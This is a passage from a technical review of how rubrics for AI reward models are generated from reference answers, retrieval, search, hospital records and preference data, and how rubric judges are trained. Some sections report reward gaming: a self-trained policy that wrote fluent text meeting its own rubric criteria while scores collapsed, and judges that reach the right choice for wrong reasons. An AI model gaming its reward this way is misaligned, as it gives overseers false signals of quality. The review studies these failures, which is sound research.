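With Rubrics on Trial and RubricArmor, every open-weight generator beat the closed ones. With RRD, the closed GPT-4o did better than the open-weight Llama-3.1-405B. These results show that the methods work without a closed generator, but the closed models tested were all small or old, so it's still unclear how open-weight generators compare with the best closed ones. The tests also used closed models for other steps. In the RRD tests, each generator also did the judging, but the sample answers always came from GPT-4o and Gemini. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge for Rubrics on Trial and RubricArmor.

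The first draft of a rubric may matter as much as its refinement. With the same judge, GLM-5.1's prompt-only rubrics scored 78.7% in Rubrics on Trial and 85.4% in RubricArmor, presumably because the instructions or the model's settings differed. That gap of almost seven points is nearly as large as the 7.5 points that Rubrics on Trial gained through refinement. RubricArmor, which started from the better draft, gained less than one point.

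Refinement also needs many more model calls than a single draft. Rubricon's drafts averaged about 20 criteria, and the judge marks each criterion three times on each of eight answers. Five drafts therefore need roughly 2,400 verdicts per prompt before Rubricon adds any criteria. The medical training run by Rezaei and colleagues needed 80 judge calls per prompt in total, although each call covered a whole rubric. A developer can reuse a refined rubric in later runs, but for 100,000 prompts, the first step alone would take about 240 million verdicts. At that scale, a cheap judge running on the developer's own machines matters more than which model writes the criteria.

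## What outside knowledge can replace a full expert rubric?

Comparing sample answers can't supply a fact that all of them lack. If none of the answers to the warfarin question mentions that some cold remedies contain ibuprofen, a model that refines its rubric from those answers can include this fact only if it has already learned it. A developer can instead give the generator outside material, such as a good answer, expert rubrics for similar questions, published documents or hospital records. People have to produce this material, but much of it already exists, so using it may be far cheaper than commissioning new rubrics.

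### Reference answers

Gunjal and colleagues built two sets of about 20,000 training prompts, one in medicine and one in science, from existing datasets with reference answers. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the scientific ones. Each model had to write 7 to 20 criteria per question, though the average was only 7.5. The models also labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a fault to avoid).

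They tried two ways of turning the rubric into a reward. The explicit method uses the usual weighted share of criteria met, with hand-set weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls. In the implicit method, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single grade from 1 to 10. The implicit method worked better overall, but a single grade doesn't show which criteria an answer failed.

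In 2025, they trained the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B this way, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The implicit method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a baseline in which the judge graded without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, the gain was up to 7%. The lead was much smaller over a second baseline, in which the judge saw the reference answer but no rubric, so much of the 31% may come from the information in the reference answer rather than the rubric format.

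A smaller experiment helps to separate the two. Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| One grade, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| One grade, judge sees the reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written from the prompt alone | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from the prompt and reference answer | 35.9% |
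| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |

Training the policy with rubrics the model wrote from a reference answer worked about as well as training it with physicians' rubrics. Expert answers were also much more useful as a source of criteria than as examples to imitate.

Gunjal and colleagues conclude that expert guidance is crucial for generated rubrics, but some of their other results weaken that conclusion. When GPT-4o wrote the rubrics without reference answers, the policy scored 34.2%, only 0.6 points below the result with physicians' rubrics. When o3-mini wrote them with reference answers, the policy scored 35.9% in one comparison and 37.2% in another, although the setup appears to be the same. Differences of about a point may therefore be chance, and the 3.9-point gain from reference answers isn't decisive.

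With this method, experts write reference answers instead of criteria, and any mistakes in those answers carry over into the rubric. One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a man with dangerously acidic blood needs in the first four hours. The reference answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents, and the rubric makes that amount an essential criterion. An answer with a different but defensible dose would fail that criterion. Experts also may not be involved at all, since Gunjal and colleagues describe reference answers as written by experts or by stronger models.

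A short reference answer leaves most of the rubric to the generator. For a question about how well boric acid dissolves, the reference is a single sentence stating that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. Only one of the seven criteria comes from that sentence. Another requires the answer to explain the effect of "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers" that the generator copied from the question. So even with a reference answer, the generator can carry a bad premise from the question into the rubric.

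### Rubrics for similar questions

Experts have already written thousands of rubrics, and a generator can use them as examples. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) tested this with the open-weight model Qwen3-14B. For each new question, a search model finds the most similar questions in a library, and the generator receives them with their human rubrics before writing its own. It received 20 examples for HealthBench and five for ResearchRubrics, a set of 101 research questions by Sharma and colleagues.

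To measure similarity, a small model compared each generated criterion with its closest match in the human rubric, and each human criterion with its closest match in the generated one. The two averages combine into a score from 0 to 1. Dhole also had a judge score physicians' answers with both rubrics, and measured how well the two sets of scores agreed:

| How the generator worked | Similarity, HealthBench | Similarity, ResearchRubrics | Rank correlation of scores, HealthBench |
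| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt alone (zero-shot) | 0.521 | 0.514 | 0.426 |
| Random examples (few-shot) | 0.548 | 0.501 | 0.466 |
| Fine-tuned on human rubrics | 0.481 | – | 0.457 |
| Trained with GRPO to match human rubrics | 0.551 | – | 0.331 |
| Retrieved examples, with reasoning | 0.558 | 0.523 | 0.495 |
| Retrieved examples, without reasoning | 0.567 | 0.576 | 0.545 |

Retrieval did best on every measure in the table, and it needs no training. The fine-tuned generator learned to reproduce the physicians' wording, but its criteria matched the physicians' meaning less closely than criteria written from the prompt alone did.

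Retrieval's advantage over random examples is smaller than it first looks, because the best retrieval generator wrote the rubric straight away, while the few-shot generator apparently reasoned first. When both reasoned first, retrieval raised similarity on HealthBench by only 0.010 and the correlation by 0.029. Skipping the reasoning added another 0.050 to retrieval's correlation, and might have helped the few-shot generator too.

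Some of what the examples teach isn't medical knowledge. In one HealthBench conversation, a woman is in labor at a rural health post with no surgery unit. In the rubric written from the prompt alone, all five criteria with negative points describe good behavior, such as "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care" (−5). A judge that followed this rubric literally would deduct points for safe advice, so an answer that did everything right would gain 17 points and lose 17.

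This mistake probably explains why the physicians' answers averaged 0.366 under the human rubrics but −0.035 under the zero-shot rubrics. Random examples were enough to raise that average to 0.397. Even with retrieved examples, the generator repeated the mistake once for the woman in labor, in a criterion worth −10.

Retrieval also made the rubrics more repetitive. The share of human criteria that the generated rubrics missed fell from 56% to 41%, but the share of closely similar criterion pairs rose from 12.6% to 17.0%. In the same example, one criterion gives 10 points for stressing the need to transfer the woman to a better-equipped hospital, and another deducts 10 for not stressing it, so the answer's advice on transfer counts at least twice. Dhole suggests merging such duplicates afterwards.

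A rubric library helps only if it contains similar questions. An expert in a new field would have to write the first rubrics from scratch, and nobody has shown how many rubrics a library needs before retrieving similar examples works clearly better than choosing them at random.

### Documents and search

Where no answers or rubrics exist, published literature may still supply criteria. ResearchQA, a benchmark of 21,400 research questions in 75 fields, takes many of its criteria from survey articles, in which specialists have already summarized what matters in a field. Each question has about 7.5 criteria, including some from a model's own knowledge and some that check citations.

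Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) have a model search for relevant knowledge before writing the criteria. Their method, DR-Rubric, is described in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* and has two stages. In the first, a research agent receives the question with instructions not to answer it. The agent looks for the facts a good answer needs, the points on which experts disagree and the mistakes models typically make. It can search up to ten times, and each search can build on earlier findings. In the second stage, a model turns the findings into separate criteria with equal weight.

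Mei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 1,000 prompts and changed only the source of the rubrics. ResearchQA and DeepResearchBench test research reports, while GPQA and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice exams:

| Source of the rubrics | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 69.9 | 39.4 | 50.8 | 73.8 |
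| Existing rubrics for the training prompts | 73.2 | 42.6 | 54.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5 with search | 73.7 | 43.0 | 54.0 | 74.8 |
| Gemini with search | 71.7 | 41.5 | 57.3 | 75.0 |
| The policy with search, first round | 70.2 | 39.2 | 57.0 | 77.5 |
| The policy with search, third round | 72.4 | 39.5 | 55.8 | 78.0 |

GPT-5's rubrics did about as well as the existing ones on research reports. Only some of the existing rubrics were written by experts, although Mei and colleagues describe them as expert-authored. Of the 1,000 prompts, 200 came from HealthBench and 400 came from the two sets by Gunjal and colleagues, where GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics. The result therefore doesn't show that search can match experts.

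It also doesn't show how much the searching helped, because the main comparisons include no rubrics that GPT-5 or Gemini wrote without searching. Many of the differences are small, and each benchmark used at most 400 questions, so chance alone could easily move a GPQA score by two or three points.

The search was also easier than it would be in practice, because the agents searched a fixed collection of relevant documents instead of the open web. When the third-round policy answered ResearchQA questions with live web search, its score fell from 72.6 to 65.8. Criteria based on live searches might also be worse.

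#### Rubrics written by the policy itself

In the last two rows of the table, the policy does the research and writes the rubrics for its own training. After each round, the improved policy writes new rubrics. This removes the need for a closed model to generate them, and it seems to work for two or three rounds.

Mei and colleagues then kept training a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to see when the method would break. After the fourth round, its average on three research and search benchmarks fell from 51.1 to 22.7, while the average reward from its own rubrics rose from 0.50 to 0.66. The model was writing fluent text that met the criteria but had little to do with the question. In the fifth round, its sampled answers became nearly identical, so GRPO had no useful differences to learn from, and training failed.

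Mei and colleagues propose a warning sign based on the share of answers that score either 0 or at least 0.99. They recommend stopping training when this share is above 0.15 and has more than doubled since the previous round. For the larger model, it rose from 0.054 to 0.195 in the third round, one round before the collapse. They report that the rule also works for a 14-billion-parameter model, but their figures don't seem to support this. That model's share rose 2.4-fold, from 0.026 to about 0.06, which is well below 0.15.

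#### When the sources are wrong

Search can also introduce false criteria. In one HealthBench question, a neurologist asks about preventing another stroke in a 72-year-old with an irregular heartbeat. The policy's first-round rubric rewarded recommending overlapping warfarin with a newer blood thinner, which conflicts with standard practice. Mei and colleagues suspect that the search found outdated or barely relevant sources and that the model lacked the knowledge to filter them out.

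The second-round rubric dropped the false criterion and gave correct dosing rules. Mei and colleagues call this self-correction, but it is a single case, and the false criterion had already been part of the first-round reward. A developer without medical knowledge could not easily have noticed the error. The physicians' rubric for this question had the correct guidance.

### What doctors did next

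Hospital records can also supply criteria, because they show how doctors treated a patient after a difficult decision. *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal et al., 2026) takes a completed hospital stay from MIMIC-IV, a large database of anonymized records, and splits it at a random point. A model given the whole stay writes a question about the next decision, a reference answer and a weighted rubric. The policy, which is the model being trained, is given only the part before the split.

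For example, the question might be whether a patient's kidney function calls for a different dose of an antibiotic. If the doctors changed the dose the next day, the generator can base a criterion on that change. The doctors made that decision as part of their work, so nobody has to pay them to write an answer.

A medical record shows what the doctors did, but not whether something else would have been better. Nagar and colleagues left out patients who died or returned to hospital within two years, so that the remaining stays would be examples of good care. But a patient's outcome doesn't always reflect the quality of the doctors' decisions, since patients can recover despite poor ones. Some criteria also penalized reasonable answers by including later events that nobody could have predicted.

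Training on these rubrics raised Qwen3-8B's score on held-out cases from 75.3% to 78.0%, about level with GPT-5's 77.8%. Merging the trained model's parameters with the original model's then raised it to 84.9%, so the reported lead over GPT-5 depends on merging. The same judge scored the answers in both training and testing. On HealthBench, the final model scored 0.415, up from 0.364.

### Experts as editors

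Nagar and colleagues also asked four doctors to review the generated rubrics. Two orthopedic surgeons checked cases involving the spine, and two family doctors checked cases involving obesity. They could reject, rewrite, add or reorder criteria. Overall, they accepted 89% as relevant, which would make editing look like a quick job. But the four worked very differently:

- One surgeon rewrote 33 criteria and added 30 over 52 cases. Many of the additions asked for a physical examination first or for proper care after surgery.
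- The other surgeon rewrote five, added none and rejected 51.
- Neither family doctor rewrote or added anything. One of them explained many verdicts at length, while the other left a single comment on 676 criteria.

The final rubric therefore depends heavily on who edits it. A high acceptance rate may also mean that a reviewer didn't check the criteria closely or settled for flawed ones.

Some of the differences reflect what the doctors value. One surgeon wanted the model to list every possible diagnosis, because missing one could be negligent. A family doctor wanted the answer first and only the most important tests, because resources are limited. The trained model wrote answers nearly three times as long as GPT-5's, and in blind comparisons the surgeons preferred it to GPT-5 86% of the time, while the family doctors preferred it 48% of the time. Both views are reasonable, and a generator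 can't infer from a patient's record which one a hospital prefers.

The doctors rejected criteria that describe faults much more often than other criteria, keeping only 38% of those with negative points. Gunjal and colleagues similarly found that removing pitfalls from their rubrics made no difference to the HealthBench score, perhaps because a generator can't reliably predict which mistakes a policy will make. If experts have time to review only part of a rubric, the criteria that describe faults may be a good place to start.

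Experts can cover far more cases by editing criteria than by writing them. *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 5,200 invented patients with over 60,000 criteria, mostly things a doctor should ask about. A model drafts several lists of criteria for each patient from a database of medical guidelines. Other model calls score the lists, check that they cover the warning signs in the guidelines and send weak lists back for revision. Clinicians then review and filter the remaining criteria. If they spent a minute on each criterion, the review would take about 1,000 hours. Writing 5,200 cases and their rubrics at the rate of the ClinConsensus physicians would take at least 52,000 hours.

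However, an editor mostly reacts to what is already on the list. In the review by Nagar and colleagues, additions amounted to only 1.2% of the generated criteria, and one person made all the additions. Omissions seem to do more harm than unnecessary criteria, so asking experts to note the essentials before they see the model's draft might help.

### How little expert input is enough?

Only a few of these studies vary the amount of expert input. In the HealthBench experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, one reference answer per question worked as well as a full rubric written by physicians. In Dhole's tests, retrieving 20 rubrics gave better agreement with the physicians' scores than fine-tuning on the whole training set, but someone still had to write the library those rubrics came from.

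RubricBench gives the most direct evidence, since two randomly chosen human criteria gave Gemini-3-Flash nearly two thirds of the accuracy gain that eight did. An expert who picked the two most important criteria might do better, and a model could write the rest.

A few examples don't always help, though. Nagar and colleagues gave two open-weight judges five examples of the doctors' verdicts, but the judges' agreement with the doctors barely changed. The doctors' standards differed so much that five examples may have been too few to convey them.

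These results come mostly from medicine and science, which have textbooks, guidelines and detailed records. The methods can draw on less material in fields where people rarely write down their standards. For the museum curator who wanted five obscure artefacts, a search agent could check the dates and cultures, but it would probably find little about which five would make a good exhibition. It might find general advice on exhibition design, but that would mostly lead to criteria that suit any exhibition, which a model can already write from the prompt.

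## Can criteria be learned from preference data?

People who can't write down what makes a good exhibition can often say which of two proposals they prefer. Choosing takes much less work than writing a rubric, and developers already have large public collections of preference pairs because they used them to train older reward models. Given a pair and its label, a model can infer criteria that would explain the choice.

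Criteria are hard to learn from preferences because many different criteria can explain the same choice. Suppose a labeller prefers Answer A to Answer B on the warfarin question, perhaps because Answer A refers the man to a pharmacist. If Answer A is also more polite, "is polite" predicts the label just as well. Xie and colleagues point out that verdicts on every criterion determine which answer scores higher, but a preference doesn't show which criteria either answer met. More pairs help rule out accidental differences, but not a quality that labellers consistently favor for bad reasons.

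### Turning pairs into rubrics

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a model the answers to a prompt and their ranking and has it write the rubric, a method called contrastive rubric generation. The model first copies the explicit requirements from the prompt, such as "fewer than two paragraphs", and labels them hard rules. It then lists specific reasons why the higher-ranked answer is better and rewrites each as a general principle, such as using original expressions.

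The instructions forbid any criterion that mentions particular facts, names or topics. "States the bleeding risk" would be invalid, and the model would have to write something like "identifies the serious risks". The rule probably stops the model from copying the preferred answer into the rubric, but it also leaves the judge to determine that bleeding is a serious risk. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for an opinion on carbon capture, backed by a dated quotation from a recent source. None of the rubric's ten criteria covers whether the quotation is real.

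Some of these rubrics don't explain the ranking, so a judge tests each one on every pair of answers to the prompt:

accuracy = pairs where the judge picks the higher-ranked answer ÷ all pairs

A rubric stays in the dataset if its accuracy is at least 0.5. For example, three ranked answers form three pairs. If the judge gets two of them right with the rubric, the accuracy is 0.67 and the rubric stays. Liu and colleagues also drop the pair the judge got wrong, so the training data contain only pairs that the judge gets right with the rubric.

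This filter is fairly weak. Many prompts have only two answers and therefore one pair, so a judge guessing at random would pass half of the rubrics for those prompts. The judge may also pick the better answer without using the rubric, so a useless rubric can pass.

In the last step, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the open-weight model Qwen3-8B on the remaining data. They trained one copy, the rubric generator, to write the rubric from the prompt alone, and the other, the judge, to choose between two answers using the rubric. They call the pair Rubric-RM.

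Rubric-RM judged an average of 70.1% of pairs correctly across ten test sets, mostly about chat and following instructions. Untrained Qwen3-8B, which wrote its own rubrics and judged with them, averaged 57.7%. Two closed models, with GPT-4.1 mini writing the rubrics and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judging, averaged 71.3%. Taking the majority of five verdicts on each pair raised Rubric-RM's average to 73.0%.

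The small model did so well partly because it learned from those same two closed models. According to the paper's appendix, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the training rubrics and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the training judgments. Once Rubric-RM is trained, developers can run it without calling either closed model.

### One shared set of criteria

Rubric-RM writes a new rubric for every prompt. An alternative is to learn one set of criteria and reuse it. People often prefer answers for similar reasons, such as accuracy, completeness or safety, so a limited set of criteria may cover many prompts. Auto-Rubric, a method from 2025, infers such general criteria from a small number of preference pairs. Sun and colleagues note that Auto-Rubric's core set is fixed for one field, so a developer has to repeat the process for each new field.

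Their own method, Support Vector Rubrics, learns a larger bank of criteria and a selector that chooses which ones to use for each prompt. It nearly matched human rubrics on RubricBench. The name comes from support vector machines, which divide examples into two classes by placing a boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. The hard cases near the boundary therefore determine its position. Sun and colleagues apply this idea to pairs of answers that are hard to rank.

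A model first proposes criteria that distinguish the preferred answer from the rejected one in each pair, and duplicates are merged into one bank. For each criterion, a judge then compares the two answers. The result, z, is the difference between their pass-or-fail verdicts, plus or minus 0.25 depending on which answer the judge thinks is better on that criterion. The margin between the answers is:

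F = sum of (α × w × z) over all criteria

Here w is the criterion's general importance, which is the same for every prompt, and α is its relevance to the current prompt. The selector sets α to zero for most criteria. Here is an invented calculation for the warfarin question, comparing Answer A with Answer B:

| Criterion | α | w | z | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explains serious risks | 0.5 | 1 | +0.25 (both pass, A is better) | +0.125 |
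| Refers the user to a professional | 0.3 | 2 | +1.25 (only A passes) | +0.750 |
| Offers an alternative | 0.2 | 1 | −1.25 (only B passes) | −0.250 |
| Margin F | | | | +0.625 |

The positive margin means Answer A wins. Training adjusts α and w to increase the margins of preferred answers. It uses the loss log(1 + e^−F), which is large when the ranking is wrong and shrinks as the margin grows.

After each round of training, the method collects the pairs whose margin is below a threshold. If the threshold were 1, the warfarin pair would be included even though its ranking is correct. For each collected pair, a model writes a new answer that looks plausible but is worse than the preferred one. The model then proposes criteria that would expose the new answer's flaw, and the method removes criteria that are rarely useful or repeat others. Sun and colleagues ran three rounds on about 36,600 preference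 pairs. For a new prompt, the judge uses the six highest-ranked criteria.

On the chat portion of RubricBench, with GPT-OSS-120B as judge, accuracy was 81.8% with learned criteria and 80.6% with human rubrics. This is surprising because a shared bank of criteria can't contain a separate fact for each prompt. A strong judge may often have the necessary knowledge already, in which case a reminder of what to check is enough. Learned criteria did less well on safety, at 83.8% compared with 92.5% for human rubrics. Sun and colleagues attribute this to rare but important distinctions, such as when to refuse, that human rubrics still capture better.

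### Training the generator and judge together

Rubric-RM's generator learns to imitate finished rubrics, but its training doesn't measure whether its own rubrics lead the judge to the right answer. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the correctness of the judge's answer as the reward. Its system, Rubric-ARM, also consists of two copies of Qwen3-8B and uses data from OpenRubrics.

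If both copies changed at once, the generator would be learning from a judge whose standards kept moving. Xu and colleagues therefore train one while keeping the other fixed. After a warm-up in which both copies imitate existing rubrics and judgments, each cycle works as follows:

1. **Store the rubrics.** The current generator writes one rubric for each prompt in a new part of the data.
2. **Train the judge.** The judge reads each pair with the stored rubric, discusses every criterion and chooses an answer. It earns a reward for choosing the labelled answer and another for following the required format. GRPO then updates the judge.
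3. **Train the generator.** The generator writes several rubrics for each prompt, and the updated judge, now fixed, applies each one. A rubric earns 1 if the judge chooses the labelled answer and 0 otherwise. GRPO then updates the generator.

GRPO provides no training signal when all the rubrics in a group earn the same reward, just as with answers. If the judge chooses correctly with every rubric, training won't correct any poor rubric in the group.

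Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8% on the same ten test sets, 4.7 points more than Rubric-RM. Training the generator before the judge lowered the average to 72.4%. Xu and colleagues explain this with a mathematical argument that generator updates are noisier early in training, because the reward depends on both the judge's errors and the differences between rubrics. But the evidence for training the judge first is thin, because most of the loss came from one test set, on precise instructions, where accuracy fell from 41.9% to 24.4%. On the other nine, the difference averaged only 0.8 points.

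#### Scoring each answer alone

Rubric-ARM compares two answers at a time, but GRPO is simpler to run when every answer has its own score. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the alternating method to produce such scores. One problem with scoring answers separately is that yes-or-no verdicts often give two answers the same total. The closed-model pipeline that averaged 71.3% when comparing pairs averaged only 42.1% when scoring answers separately.

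To reduce ties, Jiang and colleagues score each criterion using the judge's confidence. The score is the probability the judge gives to "true" minus the probability it gives to "false". Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.8, while 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.2, although a plain verdict would be "true" in both cases.

Using the judge's confidence broke 98 of 140 ties correctly on InfoBench, an instruction-following test. On IFBench, another such test, it broke 68 of 115 correctly, but random probabilities did about as well, with 67. However, the judge's confidence rarely reversed rankings that were already correct, while random probabilities did so much more often.

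A preference label doesn't say what score either answer should get, so the judge's reward also has to change. The judge scores each answer several times. A score for the preferred answer earns a reward if it is above the rejected answer's average, and a score for the rejected answer earns one if it is below the preferred answer's average. For example, suppose the preferred answer gets 0.70 and 0.50 (average 0.60), and the rejected one gets 0.65 and 0.25 (average 0.45). Both scores for the preferred answer earn a reward because they are above 0.45. For the rejected answer, 0.25 earns a reward because it is below 0.60, but 0.65 doesn't. The generator earns its reward as in Rubric-ARM, with a penalty for long or repetitive rubrics.

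The finished system averaged 73.1%. Jiang and colleagues also used it to train Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, which raised the model's average on two tests of instruction following and chat from 56.1 to 65.4. Training with Skywork, a conventional reward model, raised the average to 63.0.

The alternating stage needs only preference pairs, as Jiang and colleagues stress, but most of the improvement came earlier, in the warm-up. An untrained version averaged 57.3%, the warm-up raised this to 69.3%, and the alternating stage added 3.8 points. In the warm-up, the models imitated rubrics from OpenRubrics and judgments by GPT-5 mini, so about three quarters of the gain came from copying closed models.

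### Does the judge need the learned rubrics?

In June 2026, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, reported that Rubric-ARM's judge did better without its rubrics. They tested different combinations of judge and rubric generator on RewardBench and its successor, RewardBench 2:

| Judge | Rubric generator | RewardBench 2 | RewardBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 57.0% | 82.4% |
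| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 50.6% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Rubric-ARM | 51.6% | 78.6% |
| Rubric-ARM | None | 62.0% | 85.5% |
| Rubric-ARM | Rubric-ARM | 60.8% | 79.4% |

Joint training did help on RewardBench 2, but mainly by improving the judge. With Qwen3-8B as both judge and generator, accuracy was 50.6%. Switching to Rubric-ARM's generator added one point, and then switching to its judge added another nine. Even without a rubric, the trained judge was five points better than the original Qwen3-8B.

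These results seem to contradict the high averages reported by Xu and colleagues, but the two papers tested different things. Xu and colleagues reported only two parts of each benchmark, all concerned with chat or following instructions. Yue and colleagues also give results for each part with untrained Qwen3-8B as the judge, which show where Rubric-ARM's rubrics helped:

| Part of the benchmark | Reported by Xu and colleagues? | No rubric | Rubric-ARM's rubrics |
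| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precise instructions (RewardBench 2) | Yes | 30.0% | 39.4% |
| Hard chat (RewardBench) | Yes | 64.6% | 72.9% |
| Focus (RewardBench 2) | Yes | 74.3% | 77.7% |
| Chat (RewardBench) | Yes | 94.4% | 91.7% |
| Reasoning (RewardBench) | No | 84.1% | 81.6% |
| Factuality (RewardBench 2) | No | 52.2% | 47.7% |
| Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | No | 59.0% | 51.8% |
| Safety (RewardBench) | No | 86.4% | 68.1% |
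| Safety (RewardBench 2) | No | 69.6% | 41.1% |

Rubric-ARM's rubrics helped on three of the four parts that Xu and colleagues reported and hurt on all five that they left out. Choosing those four was reasonable, since the method is meant for open-ended requests. But like prompt-only rubrics on RubricBench, the learned rubrics do best on following instructions and worst on safety. A developer who used them to train a general chatbot would give the policy a poor signal on safety.

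Other tests support the same conclusion. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 59% for Rubric-ARM and 64% for Rubric-ARROW on the safety part of RewardBench. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on RubricBench was 55.2% without a rubric and 52.0% with Rubric-ARM's rubrics.

The result for Rubric-RM, which didn't go through alternating training, is less clear. Chen and colleagues measured 84% on the safety part of RewardBench, while Yue and colleagues measured 58%. The systems have the same name and size, so the difference probably comes from how the two groups ran the tests. Small differences between such systems are therefore weak evidence that one is better than another.

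#### Why the rubrics mislead

Yue and colleagues sampled 200 errors from each part of RewardBench 2 and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash classify why the rubrics led to wrong choices. The most common causes were missing criteria (34%) and misaligned or overly rigid criteria (24%). These errors came from untrained Qwen3-8B, so the shares may differ for Rubric-ARM, but both generate rubrics from the prompt alone. In OpenRubrics, the generator gets the answers when making training data, but the trained Rubric-RM generator writes new rubrics without them.

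Telling the judge that the rubric was only an AI-generated reference didn't stop bad rubrics from misleading it. *C2* (2026) describes a way to train a judge to ignore them. A model judges a pair of answers without a rubric, then with each of several rubrics it has written. A rubric counts as helpful if it raises the model's confidence in the answer labelled as better, say from 60% to 80%, and as misleading if it lowers that confidence, say from 60% to 35%. A rubric generator then learns to write helpful rubrics, while the judge learns to recognize misleading ones and decide without them.

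This is a better test of a rubric than the OpenRubrics filter, because a rubric gets no credit for a choice the model would have made without it. The method still needs a label for every training pair, and the judge has to recognize bad rubrics on new prompts, which have no labels.

#### A reusable guide from 100 examples

Yue and colleagues propose replacing per-prompt rubrics with a single guide for each field, which they call a skill. Each skill gives the judge a workflow for comparing answers and principles for particular situations. The workflow can include instructions that are hard to express in a flat list of criteria, such as checking for harm first and comparing style only if both answers are safe.

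Eval-Skill needs 100 labelled examples per field. The judge first evaluates the examples, then DeepSeek-V4-Flash compares its choices with the correct ones and writes five workflows. The method tests these workflows on the same 100 examples, keeps the best two and a merged version, adds principles, and selects the guide that performs best.

On RewardBench 2, the guides raised Qwen3-8B from 57.0% to 70.5% and Rubric-ARM's judge from 62.0% to 75.4%, without further training of either judge. These are large gains for so few labels, but the comparison favors Eval-Skill because its 100 examples came from the same benchmark as the test questions, while Rubric-ARM was trained on other datasets. The guides could therefore reflect that benchmark's particular standards, such as how cautious a safe answer should be.

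### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Rewarding a judge for its final choice doesn't test whether it applied the criteria correctly. A judge might pick an answer because it is longer, then mark every criterion in that answer's favor. If that choice matches the preference label, the judge gets the full reward.

Chen and colleagues tested for this with a single model that writes the criteria, compares two answers on each one, and then chooses a winner. They first trained it to imitate evaluations written by Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. They then continued training in several ways and measured both the final choice and the verdicts on individual criteria:

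| Training | Correct final choices | Correct criterion verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 72.8% | 58.6% |
| Reward for the final choice | 74.9% | 54.3% |
| STEP-GRM (rewards for both, plus reference rubrics) | 76.7% | 65.8% |
| STEP-GRM without the reward for criterion verdicts | 75.6% | 56.5% |

Rewarding only the final choice made the choices more accurate but the stated reasons worse, which a developer looking only at accuracy would have missed. Worse reasons are a problem for anyone who reads a rubric judge's verdicts to find out what an answer got wrong.

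Their solution, STEP-GRM, adds two kinds of supervision. The first comes from a probe, a small model that compares two answers on one criterion at a time. Its input leaves out the other criteria and the final choice, so they can't influence its verdict. Chen and colleagues train the probe in advance and then freeze it. During reinforcement learning, the main model receives a reward equal to the share of its verdicts that match the probe's. If its verdicts favor Answer A on four criteria and the probe's verdicts match on three of them, this reward is 0.75.

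The other addition uses a good reference rubric for each training pair. The model first writes an evaluation without the rubric. A copy of the model that is given the rubric then calculates how likely it would have been to write the same words, and training gives more weight to the parts that the copy rates as likely. Neither the reference rubric nor the probe is needed after training.

The reward for matching the probe improved the criterion verdicts the most. The 8-billion-parameter version of STEP-GRM scored 87.2% on RewardBench, compared with 78.3% for Rubric-ARM in the same tests. The probe can also be wrong, since it learned from the same large model's verdicts. Chen and colleagues checked the results against written human feedback from HelpSteer3, but they used another Qwen model to turn that feedback into verdicts. The measured improvement may therefore partly reflect agreement between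 related models.

### Who labelled the pairs?

These methods need no experts to write criteria, and most of them can run without a closed model once training is finished. Training them still required labels, and usually rubrics or judgments from a stronger model:

| System | Models imitated or used in training | Source of the preference labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rubric-RM | GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (closed) | OpenRubrics mixture |
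| Rubric-ARM | Synthetic rubrics and judgments, made as for Rubric-RM | General part of the same mixture |
| Rubric-ARROW | GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini (closed) | General part of the same mixture |
| STEP-GRM | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B (open-weight) | Four public datasets, including HelpSteer3 |
| Support Vector Rubrics | GPT-OSS-120B (open-weight) | HelpSteer3 |

Liu and colleagues describe the labels in the OpenRubrics mixture as human preferences, but many of them come from models or programs:

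- **UltraFeedback.** Liu and colleagues took the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. The paper that introduced the dataset describes the scores in its title as "scaled AI feedback". The model that gave them is generally reported to be GPT-4, a closed model, though Liu and colleagues don't name it.
- **Science and medicine.** For two datasets, MegaScience and Medical-o1, several open-weight models wrote the answers and two reward models ranked them.
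- **Verifiable instructions.** Programs checked the answers in a dataset called Synthetic-IF. An answer that passed every check became the preferred one. Liu and colleagues call these human judgments as well, which doesn't fit their own description of the procedure.

The other sources are existing collections called Magpie and Skywork-Preference. Magpie is itself a synthetic dataset, while Skywork-Preference combines several older ones.

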